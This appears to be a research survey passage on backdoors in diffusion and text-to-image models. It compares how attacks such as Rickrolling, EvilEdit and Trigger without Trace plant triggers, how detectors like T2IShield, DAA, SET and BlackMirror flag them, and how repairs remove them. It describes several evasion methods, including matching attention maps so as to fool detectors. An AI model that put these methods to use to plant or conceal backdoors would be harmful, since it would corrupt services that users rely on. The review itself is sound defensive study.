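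The search can also help attackers. In nearly half the cases, the trigger that PureDiffusion recovered worked better than the original. An attacker who refined a trigger this way needed 5 passes of backdoor training to match what the original trigger achieved after 100.

*Diff-Cleanse* (2024) also first recovers a trigger, but then prunes neurons to remove the backdoor. It reports detection accuracy close to 100% and complete removal. The paper also considers an attacker who trains the model so that clean and triggered noise activate its neurons in similar ways.

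According to Lin and colleagues, DisDet screens incoming noise by checking whether its distribution differs from that of ordinary noise. Truong and Le object that it needs candidate triggers to test. This requirement rules it out for checking a newly downloaded model, but matters less for a service screening noise that customers send, because any trigger would already be in that noise.

### An independent test

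Lin and colleagues, who developed neither defense, tested TERD and Elijah for their benchmark, BackdoorDM. TERD distinguished triggered noise from clean noise without error for the BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion attacks, which agrees with Mo and colleagues' results. These tests used simple triggers, a grey box or a picture of Hello Kitty, so they don't show how well TERD works against Truong and Le's difficult triggers.

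Elijah was less successful at removing backdoors. Lin and colleagues measured the mean squared error between the target and the images the model generates from triggered noise. An error near zero means the backdoor works, so a successful repair should raise it. The table adds the reported changes to the errors before repair and also shows FID on clean noise, where lower is better.

| Attack | Error before | Change | Error after | FID before | FID after |
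|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | +0.34 | 0.36 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | +0.13 | 0.16 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | +0.04 | 0.11 | 19.7 | 31.4 |
| Invisible trigger | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 58.2 | 18.9 |

Li and colleagues measured an error of 0.45 for a model with no backdoor, which gives only a rough sense of scale because their task and target were different. By that standard, Elijah largely removed BadDiffusion, but when it was applied to TrojDiff, triggered pictures stayed close to the target and clean pictures got noticeably worse. An and colleagues had reported that Elijah removed TrojDiff completely with little loss of quality. The choice of trigger may explain part of the difference in results, since Lin and colleagues blended an image of Hello Kitty into the noise, while at least some of An and colleagues' TrojDiff tests used a small white square.

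The last row of the table is the most worrying, because a defender who checked only picture quality would wrongly think the repair had worked. Repair greatly improved the model's clean pictures, presumably because it includes ordinary training, but had no effect on the backdoor.

### Why the invisible trigger escapes

The trigger in this test, a pattern too faint for people to see in the noise, comes from Li and colleagues' attack on models that start from noise alone. The attacker learns the trigger by alternating between two kinds of training. The first adjusts the trigger so that the current model produces the target, while keeping the change to each pixel below a limit such as 0.2. The second trains the model on clean pictures and on the target with the current trigger.

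When Li and colleagues ran Elijah on such a model, it recovered a wrong, noisy trigger that made the model produce only black pictures. Unlearning this trigger leaves the real one intact, which is consistent with the change of 0.00 in Lin and colleagues' test. Elijah might still have detected the backdoor by accident, because a batch of identical black pictures would have very low uniformity and total-variation scores, as a backdoored model's outputs should. Li and colleagues judged Elijah only on whether it recovered the trigger and target.

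One likely cause of the failure is that Elijah sets λ to 0.5. Li and colleagues train the network to output the noise plus a multiple of the trigger, and by their formula this multiple is close to 1 at the noisiest step. The real trigger therefore doesn't minimise Elijah's loss, while the empty one does. A wrong λ doesn't always prevent detection, since An and colleagues detected TrojDiff with λ set to 0.5 too. The faintness of the trigger probably also contributes. Averaging the output over 100 samples of noise leaves a random error of about 0.1 per pixel, which can easily hide a shift of at most 0.2.

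People can't see the trigger, but a defender who knew it could easily detect it statistically. Changing each of the 3,072 colour values in a small picture by 0.2 gives a trigger of length 11, which is long enough for TERD's noise check to make almost no errors. The difficult step is recovering the trigger, and Lin and colleagues didn't test whether TERD can do that for this attack.

Mo and colleagues tested fainter versions of the existing triggers. When they reduced TrojDiff's trigger to a tenth of its strength, TERD missed some backdoored models, but the models' clean pictures also became much worse, which they argue would give the attack away. Li and colleagues' attack doesn't seem to involve the same trade-off, since they report an FID of 11.8 for a backdoored model and 12.8 for a clean one. But Lin and colleagues measured 58.2 for the same attack, so Li and colleagues' result may be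 hard to reproduce.

PureDiffusion detected 97% of backdoored models whose triggers Truong and Le had limited in size to resemble ordinary noise. Most of these detections depended on its check of the generated pictures, since its check of the trigger itself caught only 24% of the models. When the backdoor had three targets instead of one, the picture check caught 52% and the trigger check caught 97%. An attacker might evade both checks by combining a size-limited trigger with several targets, but Truong and Le did not test that combination.

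None of these searches would find the trigger in Li and colleagues' image-editing attack, because that trigger is in the uploaded image and the starting noise is ordinary.

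## How can a triggered prompt to an image generator be recognised?

A text-to-image service usually draws the starting noise itself but lets users write the prompt, so a trigger in the prompt is more useful to an attacker than one in the noise. Checks on the noise, such as TERD's, don't help against a prompt trigger. Lin and colleagues warn that someone who knows the trigger could use it to get offensive pictures past a safety filter. If the trigger is a natural phrase, other users can also set off the backdoor by accident.

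Many defenses therefore check each prompt as the model processes it. Some read the model's internal activity, while others need only the pictures.

### Which part of the model each attack alters

A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, one per token. A denoising network, usually a U-Net, then uses these embeddings through its cross-attention layers. Attackers have planted backdoors at every stage of this process.

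The Rickrolling attack puts a backdoor in the text encoder. Its trigger is a single character that resembles an ordinary letter, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one. The attacker trains the encoder to give any prompt containing this character the embedding of a prompt the attacker chose, and to leave the embeddings of other prompts unchanged. Any image generator that uses this encoder then has the backdoor too.

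BadT2I fine-tunes the model on poisoned image-text pairs. One of its triggers is a zero-width space, which is invisible on screen. VillanDiffusion can hide a trigger word such as "latte" in a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that users add to a finished model. It also has a version with triggers in the noise.

EvilEdit needs neither training nor data. It rewrites the weights of the cross-attention layers so that the model treats a phrase such as "beautiful cat" as "zebra". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the formula for the new weights. If W is the original weight matrix and c_tr and c_ta are the embeddings of the trigger and the target, the formula gives the matrix W* that minimises

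‖W* c_tr − W c_ta‖² + λ‖W* − W‖²

The first term makes the trigger produce what the target used to produce, and the second keeps the change to the weights small.

Personalisation attacks misuse techniques for teaching a model a new subject, such as the user's own pet, from a few pictures. Two such techniques are textual inversion, which learns only an embedding for a new token, and DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model. The attacker links a made-up token, such as "[V]", to pictures of a cat, so that the prompt "[V] dog" produces a cat.

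What a defender can find in the pictures depends on the target. The table uses Lin and colleagues' five types.

| Target | Attacks | What triggered pictures have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | VillanDiffusion | Almost everything, whatever the prompt |
| Added patch | BadT2I | The patch, on otherwise varied pictures |
| Added object | Adapted versions of EvilEdit and BadT2I | An object that the prompt doesn't mention |
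| Replaced object | Rickrolling, BadT2I, EvilEdit, personalisation | One object missing and another in its place |
| Added style | Rickrolling, BadT2I | The style, with varied content |

Lin and colleagues proposed the added object themselves and adapted existing attacks to produce it. An added patch can also be a faint pattern covering the whole picture.

### Attention maps that look alike

In a clean model, each word's cross-attention map has its own shape. For "blonde man with glass near beach", the map for "beach" highlights different parts of the picture than the map for "man". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *T2IShield* that a trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own, presumably because it has to override the rest of the prompt.

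T2IShield averages each token's map over the 50 denoising steps and measures how much the maps differ:

F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

Here L is the number of tokens, M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the average map for token i, and M̄ is the mean of all the maps. The bars denote the Frobenius norm, which squares the difference at every position, adds up the squares and takes the square root. If all the maps were identical, F would be zero. T2IShield flags the prompt if F is below 2.5.

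Wang and colleagues report that the test had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate) of 95.0% on Rickrolling and 78.0% on VillanDiffusion. On VillanDiffusion it caught 96% of triggered prompts, but a third of the prompts it flagged were clean, even though half the test prompts were triggered. The check adds only 9 milliseconds to image generation. A second version, which trains a classifier on the covariance of the maps, raised the F1 score on VillanDiffusion to about 87% but lowered it on Rickrolling to about 91%. To prepare for editing the model, T2IShield can search a flagged prompt for the trigger by repeatedly halving the prompt and keeping the half that still produces the same picture.

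### An attack that hides the attention signal

Largely the same researchers then designed an attack, now known as Trigger without Trace, to defeat this test. In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a sentence structure as the trigger instead of a word. "The child at table drew on big paper" activates the backdoor, while "The child drew on big paper at table" does not.

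The attacker picks a sentence structure that rarely occurs in real prompts and has GPT-4o write sentences that follow it. The attacker then moves, adds or deletes words in these sentences to produce the clean examples, which are used to train the text encoder to respond only to the exact structure. Training combines three losses. One gives triggered sentences the embedding of the target, another preserves the embeddings of clean sentences, and the third makes the attention maps of triggered sentences statistically similar to those of clean ones.

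The attack success rate (ASR) was 97.5%, and T2IShield's two tests caught only 3.0% and 0.5% of the triggered prompts. Zhang and colleagues also list rates of 9.6% and 6.3% for the original Stable Diffusion, which are presumably false-alarm rates. If so, the tests flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary ones.

The attention maps may still contain some evidence of the backdoor. In a 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues ran the Frobenius test on this attack and got an AUROC of 0.94 but an F1 score of 0.7%. The test ranked most triggered prompts as more suspicious than clean ones, but almost none fell below the threshold of 2.5. A better threshold would have caught many of them, but a defender without examples of the attack wouldn't know where to set it.

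### Following the maps over time

Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), the method in that paper, measures how the attention maps change from one denoising step to the next. It focuses on the end-of-prompt token, whose embedding summarises the whole text. With a clean prompt, this token's map changes faster than the others early on, but a trigger slows the change. Wang and colleagues interpret the faster change as attention moving from the summary to the important words.

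The simpler version, DAA-I, measures the change in each map with the Frobenius norm. It subtracts the average change across the other tokens' maps from the change in the end token's map, then adds up the results over three early steps. If the total is below a small threshold, it flags the prompt as triggered. The other version, DAA-S, treats the tokens as a network in which tokens with similar maps have stronger links, and uses a differential equation to model how changes spread through it. Both versions finish after five or six of the 50 denoising steps, before the image is complete.

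In Wang and colleagues' tests on five attacks, DAA-S had an average F1 score of 79.5%, compared with 41.5% for the Frobenius test. The AUROC of DAA-S was 0.98 on Trigger without Trace but only 0.61 on BadT2I. They chose the settings and thresholds using triggered prompts from the same five attacks, though with different triggers, so detection might be worse on an unfamiliar attack.

They also tried an adaptive version of EvilEdit that leaves the end token out of its calculation. This lowered DAA-S's AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.83, while the attack's ASR fell from 80% to 56%. An attacker who trains the model could instead add a loss that matches the speed at which the maps change, much as Trigger without Trace matches their shapes.

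### Disturbing the model and watching the response

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, deliberately disturb the cross-attention. Normally, a layer computes a score S for how well each position in the picture matches each token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix the tokens' contributions V. Their detector, SET, multiplies the scores by a factor λ first:

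R(λ) = softmax(λS) · V

Softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. A λ above 1 exaggerates the differences between tokens, and a λ below 1 evens them out. For a simplified layer with two tokens, whose scores are a and b, weights p₁ and p₂, and contributions v₁ and v₂, the response changes at a rate of

p₁ p₂ (a − b)(v₁ − v₂)

A trigger can raise or lower this rate. If the trigger takes almost all the attention, p₁p₂ is close to zero and scaling has little effect. If its contribution is very different from the other token's, scaling can have a large effect. SET therefore learns how clean prompts respond to scaling and flags any prompt that responds differently.

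SET runs the first five denoising steps normally, and again with the scaling factor λ set to 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. For each value of λ, it records how much the output of selected cross-attention layers changes at each step. A small network, trained on 1,000 clean prompts, maps these measurements to a point, and SET flags a prompt if its point lies too far from the centre of the clean prompts' points.

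Li and colleagues prove that for λ near 1 the average change is roughly Γ(λ − 1)², so clean and triggered prompts can be told apart if their values of Γ differ. But the proof assumes that these values differ, and values of λ such as 0.2 and 20 are far from 1, so the case for SET depends on experiments.

NaviT2I, by Zhai and colleagues, instead alters the prompt. Li and colleagues describe it as masking one token at a time and measuring how much the network's activity changes in the early denoising steps. It adjusts for how much the token contributes to the prompt's meaning, because removing "dog" from a prompt about a dog should have a large effect even without a backdoor. It then flags prompts in which one token has an unusually strong influence, using a threshold based on clean prompts, but a trigger made of sentence structure has no single token for it to detect.

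Li and colleagues compared these methods with UFID, which examines only the pictures, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | Trigger without Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, Frobenius test | 0.999 | 0.733 | 0.723 | 0.363 | 0.409 |
| DAA-S | 0.960 | 0.820 | 0.973 | 0.766 | 0.783 |
| NaviT2I | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.708 | 0.549 |
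| UFID | 0.374 | 0.999 | 0.287 | 0.490 | 0.137 |
| SET | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.834 | 0.929 |

SET did best overall, with an average of 0.951, but its performance depends heavily on the settings. With 600 clean prompts instead of 1,000, the average fell to 0.378, which is worse than guessing. It was 0.445 with 1,200 prompts and 0.701 with 1,500. Using seven denoising steps instead of five lowered the average to 0.683. Li and colleagues suggest that too few prompts give a poor picture of normal behaviour and too many make the clean region too large, but this doesn't explain why 1,200 prompts did worse than 1,500. A defender with no triggered prompts to test on couldn't tell which settings work.

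SET also performed worse with its own threshold than expected from its AUROC. On Trigger without Trace, it classified only 64.9% of prompts correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

### Why comparing whole pictures fails

UFID needs only black-box access, so it can be used by customers of an online service, who can't read attention maps. It makes 15 variations of a prompt, generates a picture from each, and uses CLIP to measure how similar the pictures are. If the pictures hardly differ, UFID treats the prompt as containing a trigger that controls them.

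This works when the target is a fixed image, but not for most other targets. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the average similarity for several attacks.

| Attack | Target | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 0.817 | 0.945 |
| Rickrolling | Replaced object | 0.799 | 0.931 |
| Rickrolling | Added style | 0.799 | 0.806 |
| BadT2I | Replaced object | 0.748 | 0.757 |
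| BadT2I | Added patch | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| BadT2I | Added style | 0.748 | 0.764 |

When BadT2I replaces a dog with a cat, one picture may show the cat in snow and another may show it on a sofa, so the pictures vary about as much as ordinary pictures of dogs. Rickrolling's object replacement is easier to detect, probably because the attack replaces the embedding of the whole prompt and so loses details such as the snow and the sofa.

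Comparing the whole picture with its prompt also works less well when the backdoor changes only one object. Li and colleagues found that CLIP similarity between prompt and picture dropped from 0.292 to 0.198 for VillanDiffusion, but only from 0.321 to 0.305 when BadT2I replaced a dog with a cat.

### Checking the picture item by item

BlackMirror instead compares the prompt and the picture one object at a time. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, lists the objects in the picture several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of these lists. If the prompt asks for a dog beside an umbrella and the picture shows a cat, an umbrella and a tree, the umbrella matches, the dog is missing, and the cat and the tree are unexpected.

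Such mismatches are common in clean models too, and flagging all of them gave a false positive rate of 93%. BlackMirror therefore removes matched objects, such as the umbrella, from the prompt and generates five new pictures. The trigger should still be in the prompt, so the cat should appear every time, whereas the tree probably won't. The vision-language model estimates the probability that each unexpected object is present in each new picture, and that each missing object is absent. BlackMirror flags the prompt if the average probability for any object is above 0.999. Separate questions cover patches and styles.

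Across eight combinations of attack and target, BlackMirror detected 95.4% of triggered prompts with a false positive rate of 15.1%. UFID detected 79.6% with a false positive rate of 48.8%, although it did better on the fixed image. NaviT2I, which needs white-box access, detected 84.8% with a false positive rate of 9.3%. The paper's text gives BlackMirror's false positive rate as below 5% for replaced objects, but its results table lists 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit.

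BlackMirror catches fewer triggered prompts when the replacement resembles the original. It caught only 52% when BadT2I turned motorbikes into bikes, probably in part because it treats two objects as the same if one is a type of the other. Trigger without Trace, which was not among the attacks tested, might also evade BlackMirror, because removing an object from the prompt can break the sentence structure that acts as the trigger. The cat would then disappear along with the tree.

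### Learning how denoising normally proceeds

The detector in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the attention maps, the partly denoised picture and the predicted noise at each denoising step as a list of numbers. A small network, trained only on clean prompts, predicts how these numbers will change by the next step. The detector averages the squared prediction errors over short windows, typically of five steps, and flags the prompt if the largest average is too high.

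Suppose the network's error in predicting a normal step is at most η, and a trigger shifts the step by δ. The error on a triggered prompt is then at least δ − η, so the detector can distinguish triggered prompts from normal ones whenever δ is more than 2η. However, a trigger may not shift the step this much, and an attacker could train the model to keep the shift small.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the detector's AUROC was between 0.970 and 0.992 for each of five attacks, which included Rickrolling, BadT2I and EvilEdit but not Trigger without Trace. Against BadT2I, each of the three kinds of measurement gave an AUROC of about 0.6 on its own, while all three together reached 0.992. The middle of the denoising process, from step 16 to step 30, was the most informative, so this detector has to run for longer than DAA.

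Most of the other detectors were designed for models with a U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a transformer instead. On that model, the normal-dynamics detector had an AUROC of 0.927 against the Rickrolling attack, compared with 0.825 for NaviT2I and 0.401 for UFID.

### Cost, and results that disagree

The table compares what each detector needs. The times for T2IShield, DAA and UFID come from Wang and colleagues' 2025 tests on one graphics card.

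| Detector | Access | Work for each prompt | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | White-box | One complete picture | 3.2 s |
| DAA | White-box | Five or six denoising steps | 0.3–0.4 s |
| SET | White-box | Five steps, normally and with each scaling | – |
| NaviT2I | White-box | Early steps, repeated with tokens masked | – |
| Normal dynamics | White-box | About 30 steps or more | – |
| UFID | Black-box | 15 pictures | 47 s |
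| BlackMirror | Black-box | The original picture, five more, and questions about them | About 6% more than UFID |

Some of these times include work that the service would do anyway. T2IShield checks a picture that the customer requested, so it adds only 9 milliseconds. UFID generates additional pictures that are used only for detection.

Accuracy is harder to compare because papers report very different results for the same detector and attack. On BadT2I, DAA-S had an AUROC of 0.61 in Wang and colleagues' tests and 0.97 in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*. For UFID on Rickrolling, the two papers report 0.98 and 0.37. Both used Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the difference must come from the triggers, targets, prompts or implementation. Rankings within one paper are more reliable, but in every case the researchers were also testing their own detector.

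### When triggered prompts are rare

In most of these tests, half the prompts contain a trigger, but in a real service the share would be far smaller. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is triggered, and a detector catches 90% of triggered prompts with a false positive rate of 5%. For every 10,000 prompts, it would raise about 500 false alarms and an average of 0.9 correct ones, or more than 500 false alarms for each correct one.

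At the rates measured in the BlackMirror tests, NaviT2I would raise about 1,100 false flags for each true one, BlackMirror about 1,600 and UFID about 6,100. BlackMirror's average precision of 85% on the test prompts would fall to about 0.06%.

A detector that catches 90% of triggered prompts would need a false positive rate of 0.009%, or one clean prompt in about 11,000, to raise only one false alarm for each correct one. These tests are too small to measure such a rate. Wang and colleagues' 2025 dataset has 6,500 clean prompts, and BlackMirror's percentages appear to come from only 25 to 32 clean prompts per attack. The normal-dynamics detector sets its threshold by fitting a bell curve to the scores of clean prompts. If the scores followed the curve exactly, a threshold 3.75 standard deviations above the mean would give the required rate, but a fit to a limited set of prompts is weak evidence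 about scores that extreme.

A service could instead use a detector that needs little compute to choose which prompts to examine more closely. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its errors independently, an average of 25 of the 500 false alarms would remain, along with 0.81 correct flags, or about 31 false alarms for each correct flag. DAA and T2IShield both use attention maps, so they would probably make many of the same errors. Combining DAA with BlackMirror, which examines only the images, should help more.

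## Can a backdoor be removed from a text-to-image model?

A service that can't reliably tell triggered prompts from clean ones can slightly reword every prompt, so that a trigger rarely reaches the model intact. This leaves the backdoor in the weights, and removing it requires changing the model. Most removal methods require the defender to know the trigger, but a recent one needs only a single prompt that contains it.

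### Rewording every prompt

*Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) alters each prompt before it reaches the text encoder. The defense first uses a dictionary to replace characters that resemble Latin letters with the real letters, which removes a trigger such as a Cyrillic "o". It then replaces some words with synonyms or translations, turning "white cat" into "white gato", and finally adds a few random misspellings.

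Small changes to the prompt often keep the backdoor from activating because the attack ties the target to the exact trigger. One textual-inversion attack moved the embedding of "beautiful car" close to that of a chow chow, a breed of dog, so the phrase produced a chow chow. The misspelling "beautful car" still produced a car.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Either of two look-alike characters | 100% | 0% |
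| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% |
| Textual inversion | "beautiful car" or "[V]" | 100% | 0% |

It is harder to judge how much the defense harms honest users. Chew and colleagues report that it improved FID on clean captions by 6 to 13 points, but a realistic picture of the wrong thing can still get a good FID. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) scored the pictures with CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, and found that the defense severely degraded those from clean prompts. In that test the defense could swap every word, and swapping fewer should do less damage. The paper's own attack still kept an ASR of 35%. Its trigger is a sentence structure, much of which remains after words are swapped.

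The dictionary would also garble prompts written in Russian or Greek, so a service with users in many countries would have to apply it more selectively.

### Erasing the trigger word

T2IShield first has to find the trigger in a prompt it has flagged. If the prompt has eight tokens, it generates a picture from the first four and uses CLIP to compare this picture with the one from the whole prompt. If the similarity is above 0.85, the search continues within those four tokens. Otherwise it tries the other four. If neither half reproduces the picture, T2IShield treats the prompt as a false alarm. In a test on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts, this search had an F1 score of 0.86. It took 39 seconds per prompt, while generating one picture took 14.

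The search suits a one-token trigger that controls the whole picture. It would probably fail on EvilEdit's "beautiful cat" if the split fell between the two words. It would also work less well when the backdoor replaces only one object, because half a prompt produces a different background, which lowers the similarity even if that half contains the trigger.

After finding the trigger, T2IShield edits the weights so that the model treats the trigger like an empty prompt. Wang and colleagues tried two existing methods for changing what a model associates with a concept, such as an artist's style. ReFACT edits the text encoder, and UCE edits the cross-attention layers. Over 16 triggers from Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, ReFACT cut the average ASR from 97% to 1%, and UCE cut it to 20%.

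The two methods differ more in the pictures they produce. Wang and colleagues measured how similar the edited model's pictures were to those from the same prompts without a trigger. ReFACT raised this similarity from 0.52 to 0.85, but UCE left it at 0.53. UCE stopped most attacks by corrupting the picture, and a defender who looked only at the ASR would miss this. Wang and colleagues suggest that triggers are often meaningless tokens, which are easier to isolate in the text encoder than in cross-attention.

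Some triggers do have a meaning, however. If the trigger is "latte", making the word equivalent to an empty prompt stops the attack, but the model then also ignores ordinary requests for a latte.

### Using the model's clean output as a guide

A backdoored model still draws normal pictures from clean prompts, so it can supply the right answers for its own repair. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, use this in a form of distillation in which the same backdoored model is both teacher and student. The teacher gets a clean prompt, such as "starry night sky", and the student gets the same prompt with the trigger added. Training adjusts the student's U-Net to minimise

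(1 − α) · L_noise + α · L_attention

L_noise is the mean squared difference between the noise predicted by the teacher and by the student, so reducing it makes the student denoise as if the trigger were absent. L_attention applies the same measure to their cross-attention maps, averaged over the tokens, and is meant to focus the repair on the trigger's influence. Weighting the two losses equally (α = 0.5) gave the best results.

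The trigger has no attention map in the teacher, because the teacher's prompt doesn't contain it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes: random noise, a black image and the map of a random word. They tested the method on two BadT2I backdoors, one that adds a patch and one that turns the picture black and white. The table shows the share of 100 triggered prompts that produced clean pictures after the repair, as judged by people.

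| Repair | Patch | Black-and-white style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the original clean pictures with triggered prompts | 97% | 81% |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 59% |
| Distillation, noise loss only | 97% | 90% |
| With attention loss, random noise | 100% | 85% |
| With attention loss, black image | 98% | 93% |
| With attention loss, random word | 45% | 76% |

Most of the benefit comes from the distillation. With the black image, the attention loss produces one more clean picture per 100 for the patch backdoor and three more for the style backdoor, which is too few to show a real improvement. The best results for the two backdoors, 100% and 93%, also come from different substitutes. An automated image-quality score was slightly higher after distillation.

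The defender needs white-box access and the trigger, but not a clean model or the original training data. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues say the method is still fairly effective when the defender knows only part of the trigger. It also needs a clean prompt with the same meaning as the triggered one, which is easy to get when the trigger is an invisible character but takes more care when it is a phrase such as "beautiful cat". Because the method trains only the U-Net, it is a poor fit for Rickrolling, which gives the triggered prompt the embedding of another prompt, so the U-Net receives the same input as it would from an honest request for the target.

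*Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, takes a different approach. Despite its name, the method as described edits the picture during generation instead of changing the model's weights. The defender generates pictures with and without the trigger and averages each group's latents, the compressed form in which the model stores a partly denoised picture. The difference between the averages shows where and how the trigger acts. Where a new picture resembles this difference, the method blends in clean latents. It also applies a weaker correction around the edges of that region and blurs the result slightly.

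Local correction removed the BadT2I patch from every test picture, with an image-quality score of 0.70, about the same as distillation. It suits a patch in one corner better than a style, which affects the whole picture. But anyone who knows the trigger well enough to produce clean latents could delete it from the prompt. For a service that filters its own prompts, deletion takes less work than either method. Distillation makes more sense for someone who wants to share the repaired model.

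### A jump between denoising steps

*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) combines detection and repair without needing to identify the trigger. In its scenario, an outside auditor checks a company's image service. The company won't reveal the model's weights but agrees to share 500 clean prompts and a log of the noise the model predicts at each denoising step, which gives the auditor more than black-box access but less than white-box access.

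With a clean prompt, the predicted noise changes little from one step to the next. A trigger pulls the picture towards the attacker's target, and this causes a jump at some steps. The detector, TNC-Detect, therefore computes the mean squared difference between the predictions at each pair of neighbouring steps. It flags the prompt if any difference exceeds that step's threshold,

τₜ = μₜ + kₜ · σₜ

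Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the difference at step t over the clean prompts. The multiplier kₜ varies because a fixed one works badly. A threshold of three standard deviations raises too many false alarms at the later, stable steps, and one of six misses jumps at the early, noisy ones. TNC-Detect sets

kₜ = 2.5 + 3.5 · (σ_max − σₜ) / (σ_max − σ_min)

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest standard deviations among the steps it checks. The multiplier is 2.5 where clean prompts vary most and 6 where they vary least. With 50 denoising steps, the check covers roughly the first 30.

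Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector's average AUROC was 0.908, compared with 0.844 for NaviT2I and 0.648 for UFID. Detection was nearly perfect for VillanDiffusion and strong for two versions of BadT2I. For EvilEdit and a DreamBooth attack, the AUROC was about 0.81 and the detector classified only three-quarters of the prompts correctly. NaviT2I did worse on the DreamBooth attack because it uses the first step, while that backdoor disturbs the noise mainly in the middle and later steps.

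Wang, Gu and colleagues report that TNC-Detect needs an average of 8.3 denoising steps per prompt. That figure probably covers only triggered prompts, since the detector can stop at the first jump in a triggered prompt but has to check a clean one to the end. The steps are part of normal generation, so the check adds almost no computation.

The thresholds depend on the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. Changing it alters the size of the predicted noise, so thresholds measured at the usual value of 7.5 worked much worse at other values, even though the backdoor still succeeded every time. The auditor can measure separate thresholds for each value users may choose. An adaptive attacker trained the model to keep neighbouring predictions similar, which weakened detection but also noticeably reduced the quality of both clean and triggered pictures.

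### Repairing the model from one flagged prompt

The company then repairs the model with TNC-Detox, which starts from one flagged prompt. A language model writes 100 longer versions that keep the original wording and add details before or after it, so each version should still contain the trigger, even though nobody knows what it is. For each version, the company generates one picture with its own model and one with a reference model. The reference model can have other backdoors, as long as it draws this prompt normally, which a person can check by looking at a few pictures.

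Training adds noise ε to both pictures and adjusts the backdoored network M to minimise

‖M(x_ref, c) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos[M(x_ref, c), M(x_bad, c)]

where c is the prompt, and x_ref and x_bad are the noisy versions of the reference picture and the backdoored model's picture. The squared error teaches the model to recover the normal picture even though the prompt contains the trigger. The cosine term pushes the model's predictions for the two pictures apart, which disrupts the path to the attacker's target. Training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found anomalies: the first 20% for BadT2I, and the first 60% for EvilEdit and DreamBooth. The 50 updates take about three minutes on one A100 graphics card.

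The table gives averages over four attacks. Both FID columns compare the model's pictures with those of a clean model.

| Repair | ASR | FID, clean prompts | FID, triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 42.9 | 106.1 |
| ReFACT | 48.5% | 43.0 | 98.0 |
| UCE | 23.2% | 90.2 | 99.8 |
| TNC-Detox, squared error only | 39.2% | 42.0 | 65.6 |
| TNC-Detox, all denoising steps | 29.7% | 43.5 | 57.7 |
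| TNC-Detox | 1.5% | 42.4 | 48.0 |

ReFACT's results depend on the trigger. It cut the ASR to 0.5% when BadT2I's trigger was a single token, in line with its success in T2IShield, but left it at 74.5% when the trigger was a longer phrase. UCE again damaged the pictures. Against EvilEdit, which makes "beautiful dog" produce a zebra, UCE stopped the zebra but couldn't bring back the dog, because it could only replace the phrase with an empty prompt, whereas TNC-Detox learns from a picture of a dog.

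TNC-Detox worsened FID on clean prompts for three of the four attacks, for example from 36.3 to 44.4 for EvilEdit. The average doesn't show this harm because FID for DreamBooth improved from 54.8 to 35.1. The training pictures also come from a clean Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the same model supplied the pictures for the FID comparison, the scores would favour a repair that imitates it.

Restricting the repair to certain steps mainly reduces the training needed. In a test on BadT2I, training on all steps also brought the ASR down to 0.3%, but took 200 updates instead of 50 and raised FID on clean prompts to 50.6, compared with 46.6. Wang, Gu and colleagues chose the steps for each attack from its pattern of anomalies, but a company with only one flagged prompt would have less evidence for choosing them. A model with several backdoors would probably need a flagged prompt for each.

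### A benchmark with implausible results

Lin and colleagues tested T2IShield and textual perturbation in BackdoorDM, but the removal results they report are hard to believe. For Rickrolling, T2IShield lowered the ASR by 96.8 percentage points, the share of other content preserved in triggered pictures by 5.5 points, and accuracy on clean prompts by 83.41 points. Each drop equals the model's score before the repair, so all three scores fell to zero. The same happened with all five attacks tested.

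One explanation is that the edit ruined the model. An ASR of zero then wouldn't show that the backdoor was removed, because a model that can't draw a clean prompt can't draw the attacker's target either. The other tests found that UCE can do serious damage, but that ReFACT hardly affected clean pictures. The zeros could also come from an error in the table or the scoring, such as recording zero when there were no pictures to judge. An error seems more likely, because the scores are exactly zero on every measure and every attack. Either way, the figures don't show that T2IShield removes backdoors, and they aren't good evidence that it destroys models. They appeared in February 2025, in the first version of a paper that Lin and colleagues revised that July.

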